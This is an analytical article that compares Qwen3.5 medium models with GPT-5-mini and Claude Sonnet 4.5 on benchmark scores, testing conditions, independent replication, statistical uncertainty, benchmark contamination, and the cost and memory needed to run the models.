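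Alibaba applied Anthropic's repairs to the test, from the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, to every model, so they don't obviously favor the Qwen models. But they make Alibaba's scores hard to compare with results from the original test. In Alibaba's table, all three Qwen models lead GPT-5-mini by 9 to 11 points, and 35B scores highest at 81.2. Its lead of about 2 points over the larger 122B doesn't mean much, because the simulated customers add some randomness.

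Anthropic's launch chart for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate scores of 86.2 for the shop, 70.0 for the airline and 98.0 for the phone company. Their plain average is 84.7, which is 3.5 to 6 points above the Qwen models. However, Claude had help from the prompt for the airline and the phone company, where Anthropic added advice about mistakes Claude was known to make. Anthropic also changed the instructions for the phone company's simulated customer, who had sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly. Claude's airline score predates the repairs, though, and might have been higher with them.

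Artificial Analysis gave the 122B model 93.6 on the customer-service test, according to Design for Online. This is well above Alibaba's 79.5 because Artificial Analysis runs only the telecom part, where Claude also scores very high. Claude still scores higher, but it had the advantage of extra instructions from Anthropic. The evidence favours Claude on customer service but doesn't show by how much.

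VITA-Bench and DeepPlanning are harder, and all the scores are low. On VITA-Bench, 27B scores 41.9, about three times GPT-5-mini's 13.9 and above GPT-5.2's 38.2. The Qwen3.5 medium models are well behind GPT-5.2 on DeepPlanning, where it scores 44.6, nearly twice as much as any of them.

### Searching the web

BrowseComp consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. A question might describe a research paper only by where two of its authors studied. The model sends queries to a search engine, opens pages and follows promising leads, often over dozens of steps. A grader then compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives no partial credit for good searching if the answer is wrong.

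Context length limits web search because every page the model opens stays in its context as a tool output. If each page takes 8,000 tokens, a context of 256,000 tokens is full after 32 pages, even without counting the model's reasoning. A model that hasn't found the answer by then has to guess or stop.

Context folding delays that moment by deleting the oldest tool outputs. The model loses the text of those pages but can keep what it wrote about them, such as a note that a certain university had been ruled out. Deleting the pages makes room and may also reduce distraction, since most old pages in a long search are irrelevant.

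The rule for clearing old tool outputs can change a score a great deal. The 397B model scored 69.0 on BrowseComp with simple context folding, which clears only the earliest outputs, and 78.6 with a stricter rule called "discard-all", which clears all the old ones. SemiAnalysis lists this 9.6-point difference among the caveats that Qwen attaches to its scores.

It is unclear whether GPT-5-mini also had folding. Qwen's footnote describes it for most "search agents built on our model" and doesn't mention agents built on other models. GPT-5-mini's 400,000-token context window is larger than the Qwen models' standard one, so it would have taken longer to fill, but a long search can still fill it. If GPT-5-mini had no folding, the scaffold could account for a fair part of 122B's 15.7-point lead on BrowseComp.

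WideSearch provides a partial check on how much folding helped, because Alibaba ran it with a 256,000-token window and no context management. The model gathers many facts into a table, such as a list of institutions with several details about each, and the grader compares the entries with a reference table. The Qwen models lead GPT-5-mini by 10 to 14 points, nearly as much as their 13 to 16 point lead on BrowseComp, so folding can't be the main reason for their success at search in general.

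Folding seems to have some effect on rankings, judging by the larger models. Qwen's 397B model beats GPT-5.2 by 3.2 points on BrowseComp, where Qwen used folding, but trails it by 2.8 points on WideSearch, where Qwen did not.

The lead is even wider in Chinese for two of the models, with 122B and 35B beating GPT-5-mini by about 20 points on BrowseComp-zh, while 27B beats it by nearly 13. On Seal-0 the lead is 7 to 13 points, but GPT-5-mini is a weak baseline there, since gpt-oss-120b scores 45.1, above both 122B and 35B. Neither Alibaba nor Anthropic included a web-search score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its launch results, so those results don't support a claim that the Qwen models beat Claude at search.

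### Operating a computer

An OSWorld task might be to sort a column in a spreadsheet and save the file. A script then opens the file and checks the order of the column. The model has to click accurately and plan sensibly, because a wrong menu choice early on can spoil the later steps.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 61.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. That is 3.4 points more than 122B, 5.2 more than 27B and 6.9 more than 35B. The test has a few hundred tasks, so each score has a standard error of between 2 and 3 points. Chance could therefore explain the gap with 122B, but probably not the gap with 35B. Alibaba most likely copied the 61.4 from Anthropic's announcement, which gives the same score. Anthropic allowed up to 100 steps per task and averaged four runs. Alibaba doesn't give the step limit for its own models, and a lower limit would have put them at a disadvantage.

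The Qwen models have nevertheless improved quickly. The older Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B scored 38.1, about 20 points below 122B. Alibaba's 397B model scored 62.2, just above Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-mini has no score, but Alibaba lists GPT-5.2 at 38.2, so the smaller and older GPT-5-mini probably would not have come close to the Qwen3.5 models in the same set-up.

ScreenSpot Pro tests one part of using a computer, which is finding an item on the screen. The model is given a high-resolution screenshot of professional software, such as a design program, and an instruction that refers to one item, which can be a tiny icon in a crowded toolbar. It replies with a position, which counts as correct if it falls on the item. Claude scores 36.2, and the Qwen models score about twice that.

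Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better at using a computer, even though it is much worse at finding the right spot to click. Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern, with 45.7 on ScreenSpot Pro and 66.3 on OSWorld-Verified. The everyday programs in OSWorld-Verified have larger buttons than the professional ones in ScreenSpot Pro, and a model that misses can look at the next screenshot and try again, whereas ScreenSpot Pro allows only one try. The tester's software may also have shrunk the large screenshots before Claude saw them, or read Claude's click positions on the wrong scale. A scale mismatch could also explain Claude's low score on RefSpatialBench. Qwen models can also rank differently on the two tests. The 397B model scores almost 5 points lower than the 122B model on ScreenSpot Pro but 4 points higher on OSWorld-Verified.

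OSWorld-Verified is the more relevant of the two benchmarks for office tasks on a desktop, and on Alibaba's own figures Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the better choice. On AndroidWorld, which tests phone tasks, the 35B model scores 71.1, beating the 122B model by 4.7 points and the 397B model by 4.3. Alibaba gives no AndroidWorld score for GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

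## Were the test conditions equal, and did outside testers get the same scores?

On at least four text tests, Alibaba seems to have compared its models with GPT-5-mini at the highest reasoning level, using scores that probably came from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis also tested the 122B and 35B models, and six of its eight scores were within 2.5 points of Alibaba's on the same tests. Alibaba doesn't state the settings for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the image tests. Even with equal settings, SWE-bench Verified wouldn't give a reliable comparison, because many of its problems have faulty tests and leading models were trained on some of the solutions.

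### Where GPT-5-mini's text scores came from

GPT-5-mini reasons at the medium level unless the user picks another. Qwen's model card doesn't state the level used for its GPT-5-mini scores, but readers can compare them with scores at known levels. Three sites copy scores at known levels from Artificial Analysis: Design for Online's *OpenAI*, LLMBase's *GPT-5 mini (medium)* and Dataconomy's *GPT-5 mini (minimal)*. The last column of the table below shows OpenAI's own results.

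| Test | Alibaba | Artificial Analysis, probably high | Artificial Analysis, medium | Artificial Analysis, minimal | OpenAI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 82.8 | 82.8 | 80.3 | 68.7 | 82.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.7 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 77.5 | – |
| IFBench | 75.4 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 45.6 | – |
| AA-LCR | 68.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 35.7 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.4 | 19.7 | 14.6 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
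| LiveCodeBench | 80.5 | 83.8 | 69.2 | 54.5 | – |

Design for Online doesn't state the reasoning level. It was probably high, because every score in that column is above the medium score and the GPQA score is half a point from OpenAI's.

Alibaba's first four scores match Artificial Analysis's to the decimal, which seldom happens when two testers run the same model separately. If each of the six tests had a one-in-ten chance of a match, which is generous for a test as small as GPQA Diamond, four or more would match about once in 800 cases. Alibaba almost certainly took these four scores from Artificial Analysis.

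Alibaba may also have taken its maths scores for GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b from another source. It lists GPT-5-mini at 89.2 and 84.2 on the two HMMT contests, and gpt-oss-120b at 90.0 on both. All four are percentages that four attempts at each of 30 problems could produce (GPT-5-mini would have got 107 and 101 of 120 answers right). Five of the six scores for the new Qwen models don't fit that pattern, so those models probably had a different number of attempts.

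Alibaba treated GPT-5-mini fairly by using an independent tester's scores for it at the high level, and this made Alibaba's own models look less impressive. Against GPT-5-mini's medium scores, 122B would have led by 6.3 points instead of 3.8 on GPQA Diamond, and by 4.9 instead of 0.7 on IFBench. It would also have won AA-LCR by 0.9 points instead of losing by 1.1.

Alibaba's and OpenAI's scores for GPT-5-mini are also close on two agentic tests. On TAU2-Bench, OpenAI reports 60.0 for the airline part, 78.3 for retail and 74.1 for telecom, an average of 70.8, while Alibaba reports 69.8. On SWE-bench Verified, Alibaba reports 72.0 and OpenAI 71.0, but OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they didn't run reliably on its systems. OpenAI's score on all 500 would be between 67.7 (if the model failed all 23) and 72.3 (if it solved them all), so Alibaba's score is near the top of the possible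 range.

GPT-5-mini performs worse on its default setting than these scores suggest. The drop is small on MMLU-Pro but almost 15 points on contest programming. More reasoning also costs more because it uses more tokens. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), the full-size GPT-5 used 82 million tokens on the company's set of tests at the high reasoning level and 3.5 million at the minimal level. Its composite score was 68 at high, 67 at medium, 64 at low and 44 at minimal.

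### The settings for image tests

OpenAI's image and video scores for GPT-5-mini are up to 9 points higher than the ones Alibaba reports. Part of that gap could be because Alibaba ran the model at the medium reasoning level. The close match on GPQA Diamond, a text test, isn't evidence against this if Alibaba copied GPT-5-mini's text scores instead of running those tests itself.

Less is known about how Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested. It reasons at length only if the user turns on a feature called extended thinking and sets a token budget for it. Alibaba's column heading has only the model's name, so it doesn't show whether extended thinking was on or what the budget was. Alibaba also doesn't say in the model card how many attempts Claude had, or whether large images were shrunk before being sent to it.

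Turning reasoning on or off can change a model's scores considerably. Artificial Analysis tested 122B both ways, as reported in Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B (Non-reasoning)*. With reasoning on, its score rose from 82.7 to 85.7 on GPQA Diamond and from 14.8 to 23.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. The effect on image tasks is harder to predict, since one test of image distortions found that 27B did better without reasoning.

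Judging by the few scores that can be compared with Anthropic's own, Alibaba doesn't appear to have handicapped Claude, but most of the 36 rows remain unchecked. Without the two most suspicious tests, the 122B model still leads Claude by about 10 points on average. Running Claude without its reasoning mode would explain the whole lead only if it lowered Claude's scores by that much across the tests.

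### What Artificial Analysis found

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts and marks the answers by the same rules. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developers allow and retries a failed request up to 30 times. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value, as Qwen does (1.0 for general reasoning). These are the company's current rules, and some details may have been different when it tested the Qwen models in early 2026.

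The table shows its scores next to Alibaba's. The figures for 122B are in Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B (Reasoning)* and on Design for Online, and those for 35B are in Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)*. Dataconomy omits the decimal point in some figures, printing 85.7% as "857%", but the two sites agree on the figures for 122B.

| Test | 122B, Alibaba | 122B, Artificial Analysis | 35B, Alibaba | 35B, Artificial Analysis | GPT-5-mini, Artificial Analysis |
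|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 86.6 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 82.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.3 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| IFBench | 76.1 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| AA-LCR | 66.9 | 66.7 | 58.5 | 62.7 | 68.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | – | 42.0 | – | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | – | 31.1 | – | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| TAU2-Bench, phone company only | – | 93.6 | – | 89.2 | 68.4 |

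On the four shared tests, Artificial Analysis' scores average 0.9 points lower than Alibaba's for 122B and 1.0 points higher for 35B, so Alibaba doesn't seem to have inflated its results on these tests. On AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis gave 35B a score 4.2 points higher than Alibaba's. With that score, 35B trails GPT-5-mini by 5.3 points instead of 9.5, which is still the largest deficit of either Qwen model on these four tests.

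The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where both Qwen models scored lower in the outside run and GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. 122B's lead over GPT-5-mini shrinks from 5.9 points to 3.7, and 35B's lead of 3.0 disappears. Differences in set-up, such as a different grading model or the inclusion of questions with images, could easily have caused this. GPT-5-mini's score differs by 3 points between OpenAI's run and Artificial Analysis's.

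Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) vs. Qwen3.5 27B (Reasoning)* has since listed 21% for 35B on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly above the 19.7% that Dataconomy copied in April. It lists 24% for 27B, practically the same as Alibaba's 24.3%. On a revised version of AA-LCR, it lists 78% for 27B and 72% for 35B. Those percentages aren't comparable with Alibaba's, but the 6-point gap between the models is close to the 7.6-point gap in Alibaba's table.

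Neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI found the wide Qwen lead that Alibaba reported in command-line work. On Terminal-Bench Hard, Artificial Analysis found GPT-5-mini ahead of both Qwen models. Its scores all fit a total of 132 attempts, such as three attempts at each of 44 tasks. With 44 tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to conclude that GPT-5-mini is better. Still, Vals AI also found GPT-5-mini slightly ahead of Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.

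Outside testers found a larger lead for Qwen on customer service than Alibaba did. In their results, Qwen's 122B model leads GPT-5-mini by 25 points on the phone-company tasks, and it would still lead by 19.5 points using OpenAI's higher score of 74.1 for GPT-5-mini. The 9.7-point lead Alibaba reports is an average over phone-company, airline and shop tasks, so Qwen's lead is probably much smaller on the other two.

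Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond are usually reliable. The research group Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight models with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average. An older Qwen 3 model scored 71.1 in Alibaba's run and 70.7 in Epoch AI's. The comparison could only have detected large exaggerations, because Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points.

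Scores on agentic tests are much harder to reproduce. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. MiniMax, another model developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one. A new scaffold can easily cause a drop as large as the 5 points between 35B's score in Alibaba's run and Flash's in Vals AI's.

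Open models can also score lower because some of the companies that host them do it badly. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, some hosts returned empty or shortened answers, and others set a lower output limit than they advertised. gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens to perform at its best on GPQA Diamond, and several hosts didn't allow that many. For 122B, Design for Online lists a maximum output of 65,536 tokens, while Qwen's sample code for the medium models allows 81,920. A host with the lower limit would cut off the longest reasoning, and the model would fail those questions. Qwen also advises keeping a context of at least 128,000 tokens to preserve the models' reasoning ability, so someone who runs 27B on a home computer with a smaller context may not get the published scores.

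### How much of a lead could be chance

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the standard error of 122B's 86.6% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.866 \times 0.134}{198}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 points. For GPT-5-mini's 82.8% it is 2.7 points. If the two models had faced separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.024^2 + 0.027^2} \approx 0.036.$$

122B's lead of 3.8 points is about one standard error. If the two models were equally good, 122B would still lead by at least that much about one time in seven. The 95% range for the true lead is roughly −3 to +11 points.

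But both models answered the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. Only the questions on which they differ affect the lead. Let $b$ be the share that only 122B gets right and $c$ the share that only GPT-5-mini gets right. The lead is $b-c$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{198}}.$$

If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 26% of the questions, and the formula would again give a standard error of 3.6 points. If they differ on 12%, the standard error falls to 2.4 points and the lead is about 1.6 standard errors. The lowest possible share is 3.8%, which would mean that 122B correctly answered every question that GPT-5-mini got right. The standard error would then be 1.4 points, and the lead would be hard to attribute to chance. Alibaba's card gives only totals, so readers can't work out which case applies.

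Repeated runs help in a different way. A reasoning model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Averaging over $R$ runs reduces that noise, but doesn't add any new questions. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{198}\left(V + \frac{W}{R}\right),$$

where $V$ comes from some questions being harder than others for the model, and $W$ from the model's inconsistency on the same question.

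Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. It reports a standard error of 2.2 points for GPT-5's score of 84.5 and 2.0 points for Grok 4's score of 87. With a single run, the standard errors would be 2.6 and 2.4 points, respectively. Those reductions imply that $W$ is around 30% of the total. If the same is true of 122B, 16 runs would lower its standard error only from 2.4 points to about 2.1.

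If we only want to know which model is better on these 198 questions, $V$ drops out and averaging repeated runs greatly reduces the standard error. With the same 30% assumption, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points for single runs and 0.5 for 16 runs of each model. A lead of 3.8 points would then be convincing, but Alibaba doesn't state how many runs it averaged. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on this test under different prompts and temperatures, and that its scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same.

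122B's lead on GPQA Diamond alone is therefore weak evidence that it knows more science than GPT-5-mini. The 2.9-point lead that Artificial Analysis measured adds little, because it comes from the same 198 questions. The 3.0-point lead on MMLU-Pro is better evidence. That test has 12,032 questions, so the standard error of the difference is less than 0.5 points even without pairing the two models' answers by question. The lead is more than six standard errors, which chance can't explain, though a difference in prompts could explain some of it.

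### Training on the test questions

A second tester can't detect whether a model learned the answers in training, because memorised answers would be correct in both tests. This is a concern for the knowledge tests, which are old and public. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its composite score because the best models were scoring around 90%, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives leaked questions as one possible reason for the high scores. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is now 96.3%.

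The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created the test in 2024, when engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. On 23 February 2026, the day before the Qwen release, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the test. It explains why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One reason is that the tests reject good solutions. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that demanded a detail the problem description doesn't mention. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails. Other tests check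 more than the description covers. One problem from SymPy, a maths library, describes a single bug, but its tests also check fixes for two others.

About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. Some later models have scored higher. If OpenAI's labels are right, Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.0% in Vals AI's set-up, passed at least 67 of the faulty problems, and Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 86.0%, passed at least 12. The models may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or memorized them.

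OpenAI's other reason is evidence that GPT-5.2 remembered information about the problems. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, from Django, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the release notes for a later Django version.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. Another model judged how much their answers revealed, and people checked the worst cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and fix from little more than the problem's ID.

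The experiment didn't include GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or any Qwen model. But the problems come from 12 popular public projects, and OpenAI found leaks in models from three companies, so it would be surprising if the models in Alibaba's comparison had seen none of the problems. The comparison would be unfair if some had seen more than others. Remembering five solutions can raise a score by one percentage point, which is more than the 0.4 points between 27B and GPT-5-mini. Alibaba's score for 27B on SWE-bench Verified has also changed by more than that, from 72.4 to 75.0 in its table for the later Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

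OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. The best scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Problems written after a model's training are a better safeguard against memorisation. 27B nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-rebench's new problems from February 2026, whereas it should have fallen well behind if its SWE-bench Verified score came mainly from remembered solutions. The February set is small, and because the two benchmarks differ in difficulty and scaffold, the size of a model's drop from one to the other doesn't measure leakage. Still, the result makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of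 27B's coding ability. The February set has no results for 122B or GPT-5-mini, so their tie at 72.0 is weaker evidence than 27B's result.

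## How much cheaper were the Qwen models?

All four Qwen models cost far less per token than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but whether they cost less than GPT-5-mini depends on where the customer buys them. At Alibaba's Singapore prices, Flash is cheaper than GPT-5-mini, 35B costs the same, and 27B and 122B cost more. At Alibaba's prices for Virginia, Frankfurt and mainland China, all four are cheaper than GPT-5-mini for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The cost of a finished task is less certain, because some models use many more tokens than others for the same work.

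### Prices per token

Companies charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for the tokens it reads (input), because the model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. The last column below is the cost of a request with 10,000 input tokens (about 15 pages) and 2,000 output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the example |
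|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.0018 |
| 35B | $0.25 | $2.00 | $0.0065 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 | $2.00 | $0.0065 |
| 27B | $0.30 | $2.40 | $0.0078 |
| 122B | $0.40 | $3.20 | $0.0104 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.0600 |

The Qwen prices are the Singapore ones in Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026), which dates from 1 April. GPT-5-mini's prices come from OpenAI and Claude's from VentureBeat. For 122B, the calculation in dollars is

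$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.40 + 2{,}000 \times 3.20}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0104.$$

In this example, Claude costs about 33 times as much as Flash, nine times as much as 35B and nearly six times as much as 122B. But 122B costs 60% more than GPT-5-mini, and 27B costs 20% more. 122B is also expensive for an open model. Artificial Analysis puts the median for open models of similar size at $0.30 for input and $0.90 for output.

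35B's output costs five times as much as Flash's, even though Flash is the hosted version of 35B. Someone using Alibaba's Singapore service therefore has little reason to choose 35B, unless they want to try the exact open model before running it themselves.

### Regions and long prompts

Alibaba charges much less in some other regions. The table shows input and output prices per million tokens.

| Model | Singapore | Virginia, Frankfurt and mainland China, up to 128,000 input tokens | The same three, 128,000 to 256,000 input tokens |
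|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | $0.10 / $0.40 | $0.029 / $0.287 | $0.115 / $1.147 |
| 35B | $0.25 / $2.00 | $0.057 / $0.459 | $0.229 / $1.835 |
| 27B | $0.30 / $2.40 | $0.086 / $0.688 | $0.258 / $2.064 |
| 122B | $0.40 / $3.20 | $0.115 / $0.917 | $0.287 / $2.294 |

At the lower prices, the example request costs $0.003 with 122B, less than half its cost with GPT-5-mini. With Flash, it costs $0.0009.

Two launch reports gave different figures for Flash because they quoted prices for different regions. Zhang and Xing reported the mainland input price, which starts at 0.2 yuan (about three cents) per million tokens. VentureBeat reported the Singapore price of ten cents.

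A company that has to keep its data out of China may have to pay the higher price for Alibaba's Singapore service, which can use computers anywhere except mainland China. The cheaper service in Virginia and Frankfurt stores data locally but can use computers worldwide, and Alibaba Cloud doesn't list the same exception for it. In April, Alibaba also offered Flash on computers inside the European Union at $0.10 and $0.40, but it had no Qwen3.5 model in its US-only service.

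Long prompts can cancel the regional discount. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, the length of the prompt determines the price of every token in the request, not just those above a threshold. A request to 122B in Virginia with 128,000 input and 2,000 output tokens costs about 1.7 cents. Adding 1,000 input tokens raises that to 4.2 cents. GPT-5-mini costs 3.6 cents in both cases, so 122B goes from less than half its price to 15% more. Flash in Singapore has the same price per token for all prompts of up to a million tokens, so it is cheaper there than in Virginia for prompts over 128,000 tokens.

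Alibaba has kept these prices for the medium models but charges more for a successor, Qwen3.8-27B. In Beijing, it costs five times as much as Qwen3.5-27B for input and two and a half times as much for output. OpenAI also charges more for its newer GPT-5.4 mini, which costs $0.75 per million input tokens, three times as much as GPT-5-mini.

### Repeated input and tool fees

At each step, an agent sends the model mostly the same text plus a little more. Some services store the earlier text and charge less to read it again. For GPT-5-mini, OpenAI charges $0.025 per million tokens of this cached input, a tenth of the normal input price. For Flash, Alibaba charges $0.01 per million tokens, plus $0.125 per million to store the text.

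The three open models don't seem to get this discount on Alibaba's service. Artificial Analysis calculates an average price on the assumption that 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output. Its figure for 122B is $0.68 per million tokens, which is only possible if cached input costs the full $0.40:

$$0.7 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 3.20 = 0.68.$$

The same mix costs $0.27 with GPT-5-mini and $0.07 with Flash (ignoring the storage charge). At Singapore prices, 122B therefore costs about 2.5 times as much as GPT-5-mini for long agentic tasks, compared with 1.6 times in the simple example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still cost at least $2.10 even if its cached input were free.

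Flash's built-in tools can cost more than its tokens. VentureBeat lists web search at $10 per 1,000 calls, or one cent each, which is more than five times the cost of all the tokens in the example request.

### Outside hosts

Other companies can host the open models and set their own prices. The lowest price for 35B is well below Alibaba's Singapore price, while the lowest price for 122B is close to GPT-5-mini's.

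| Model | Seller or source of the price | Input / output, per million tokens | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | lowest price on CloudPrice | $0.065 / $0.26 | $0.0012 |
| 35B | Design for Online | $0.14 / $1.00 | $0.0034 |
| 27B | Design for Online | $0.20 / $1.56 | $0.0051 |
| 122B | Libertai | $0.25 / $1.75 | $0.0060 |
| 122B | OpenRouter | $0.26 / $2.08 | $0.0068 |

The 35B and 27B prices come from Design for Online's pages on those models. The Flash prices come from CloudPrice's page on Flash, and the Libertai prices come from CloudPrice's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B Thinking*. The price for OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to other hosts, comes from LLM Reference's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*.

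Some of these may be Alibaba's own prices with a discount. OpenRouter's 122B prices, $0.26 for input and $2.08 for output, are exactly 35% below Alibaba's Singapore prices, and LLM Reference lists the same prices under an Alibaba Cloud service. The Flash price on CloudPrice is also exactly 35% lower, as is the 27B price after rounding. The 35B price doesn't fit this pattern, so it probably comes from an independent host. Not every host is cheaper, since Novita charges the full $0.40 and $3.20 for 122B.

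A low price saves little if the host runs the model badly, because a user who has to repeat a failed request pays for it twice.

### How many tokens the models use

Reasoning counts as output, so users pay for it. The example assumes every model writes 2,000 tokens, which is unlikely. With the same 10,000 input tokens, 122B could write 17,500 output tokens before it cost as much as Claude does with 2,000, and Flash could write 13,750 before it cost as much as GPT-5-mini does with 2,000. Those margins are large, but hard problems can exceed them. If 122B used all 81,920 reasoning tokens Alibaba allows, the reasoning alone would cost 26 cents.

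Artificial Analysis counts the output tokens that each model needs for its Intelligence Index, a fixed collection of tests. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these totals:

| Model | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 million |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 69 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 86 million |
| 27B | 98 million |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 109 million |
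| Qwen3.5-9B | about 260 million |

Qwen3.5 27B used 42% more tokens than GPT-5.1. The much smaller 9B model used more than twice as many as 27B, so a smaller model doesn't necessarily make a task cheaper. At Alibaba's Singapore price, 27B's 98 million output tokens cost about $235. The same money would buy 118 million output tokens from GPT-5-mini.

The article doesn't give totals for 122B, 35B, GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

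Artificial Analysis has since published the average cost per task in the index, a figure that combines prices and token use. The figures come from three of its comparisons: *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B*, *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* and *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B*. Only figures from the same version of the index are comparable, because the tasks change between versions.

| Index version | Model and setting | Cost per task |
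|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 122B, no reasoning | $0.20 |
| 4.1.1 | 35B, no reasoning | $0.24 |
| 4.1.1 | Qwen3.8-27B, low reasoning | $0.26 |
| 4.1.1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | $0.69 |
| 4.3.2 | GPT-5.6 Terra, medium reasoning | $0.18 |
| 4.3.2 | 122B, with reasoning | $0.32 |
| 4.3.2 | GPT-5.6 Terra, high reasoning | $0.34 |

35B costs 20% more per task than 122B, even though 122B's input and output tokens each cost 1.6 times as much. If Artificial Analysis used Alibaba's prices for both, 35B must have used about 1.9 times as many tokens (1.2 × 1.6). Perhaps the weaker model takes more steps to finish an agentic task, or makes more mistakes that it has to correct.

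The coding tests on SWE-rebench fit this explanation. 35B used about twice as many tokens per problem as 27B and Claude, and most of the tokens were probably input. At full input prices, a problem would cost about $1.20 with 35B, $0.78 with 27B and $7.20 with Claude. Caching could cut Claude's bill a lot, so the price gap between Claude and the Qwen models may be smaller. 27B looks like a better buy than 35B for repairing software because it solved more problems for less money.

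There is no equally direct comparison with the two American models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 mini (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives no cost per task for GPT-5-mini, and none of the three comparisons above includes Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cost advantage can also disappear quickly as new models are released. At medium reasoning, OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Terra costs 44% less per task than 122B and scores nearly twice as high on the index.

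GPT-5-mini's four reasoning levels also give users more control over costs than 35B's on-off switch, according to Doubleword's page on 35B.

Users also have to wait for the models to start answering. Artificial Analysis measured 149 tokens per second for 35B and 75 for 27B on Alibaba's service. It lists a wait of 15.5 seconds before 35B starts its answer and 32.2 seconds for 27B. At those speeds, both waits correspond to almost exactly 2,000 reasoning tokens, so Artificial Analysis probably assumed a fixed reasoning length for both models. The waits therefore don't show which model reasons for longer.

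### How much memory the open models need

Anyone who downloads the weights can avoid token prices altogether, but needs a computer with enough memory. The weights alone take up

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}.$$

| Model | 16 bits (uncompressed) | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits plus 20% working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 16 GB |
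| 35B | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB | 21 GB |
| 122B | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB | 73 GB |

The 20% is a rough allowance for the text the model is working on. CloudPrice seems to use the same allowance, because its estimate of 293 GB for 122B is 1.2 times the size of the uncompressed weights. Real files are somewhat larger than the table suggests, because the exact parameter counts are about 3% higher than the names imply and most 4-bit formats store extra numbers that help restore the original values.

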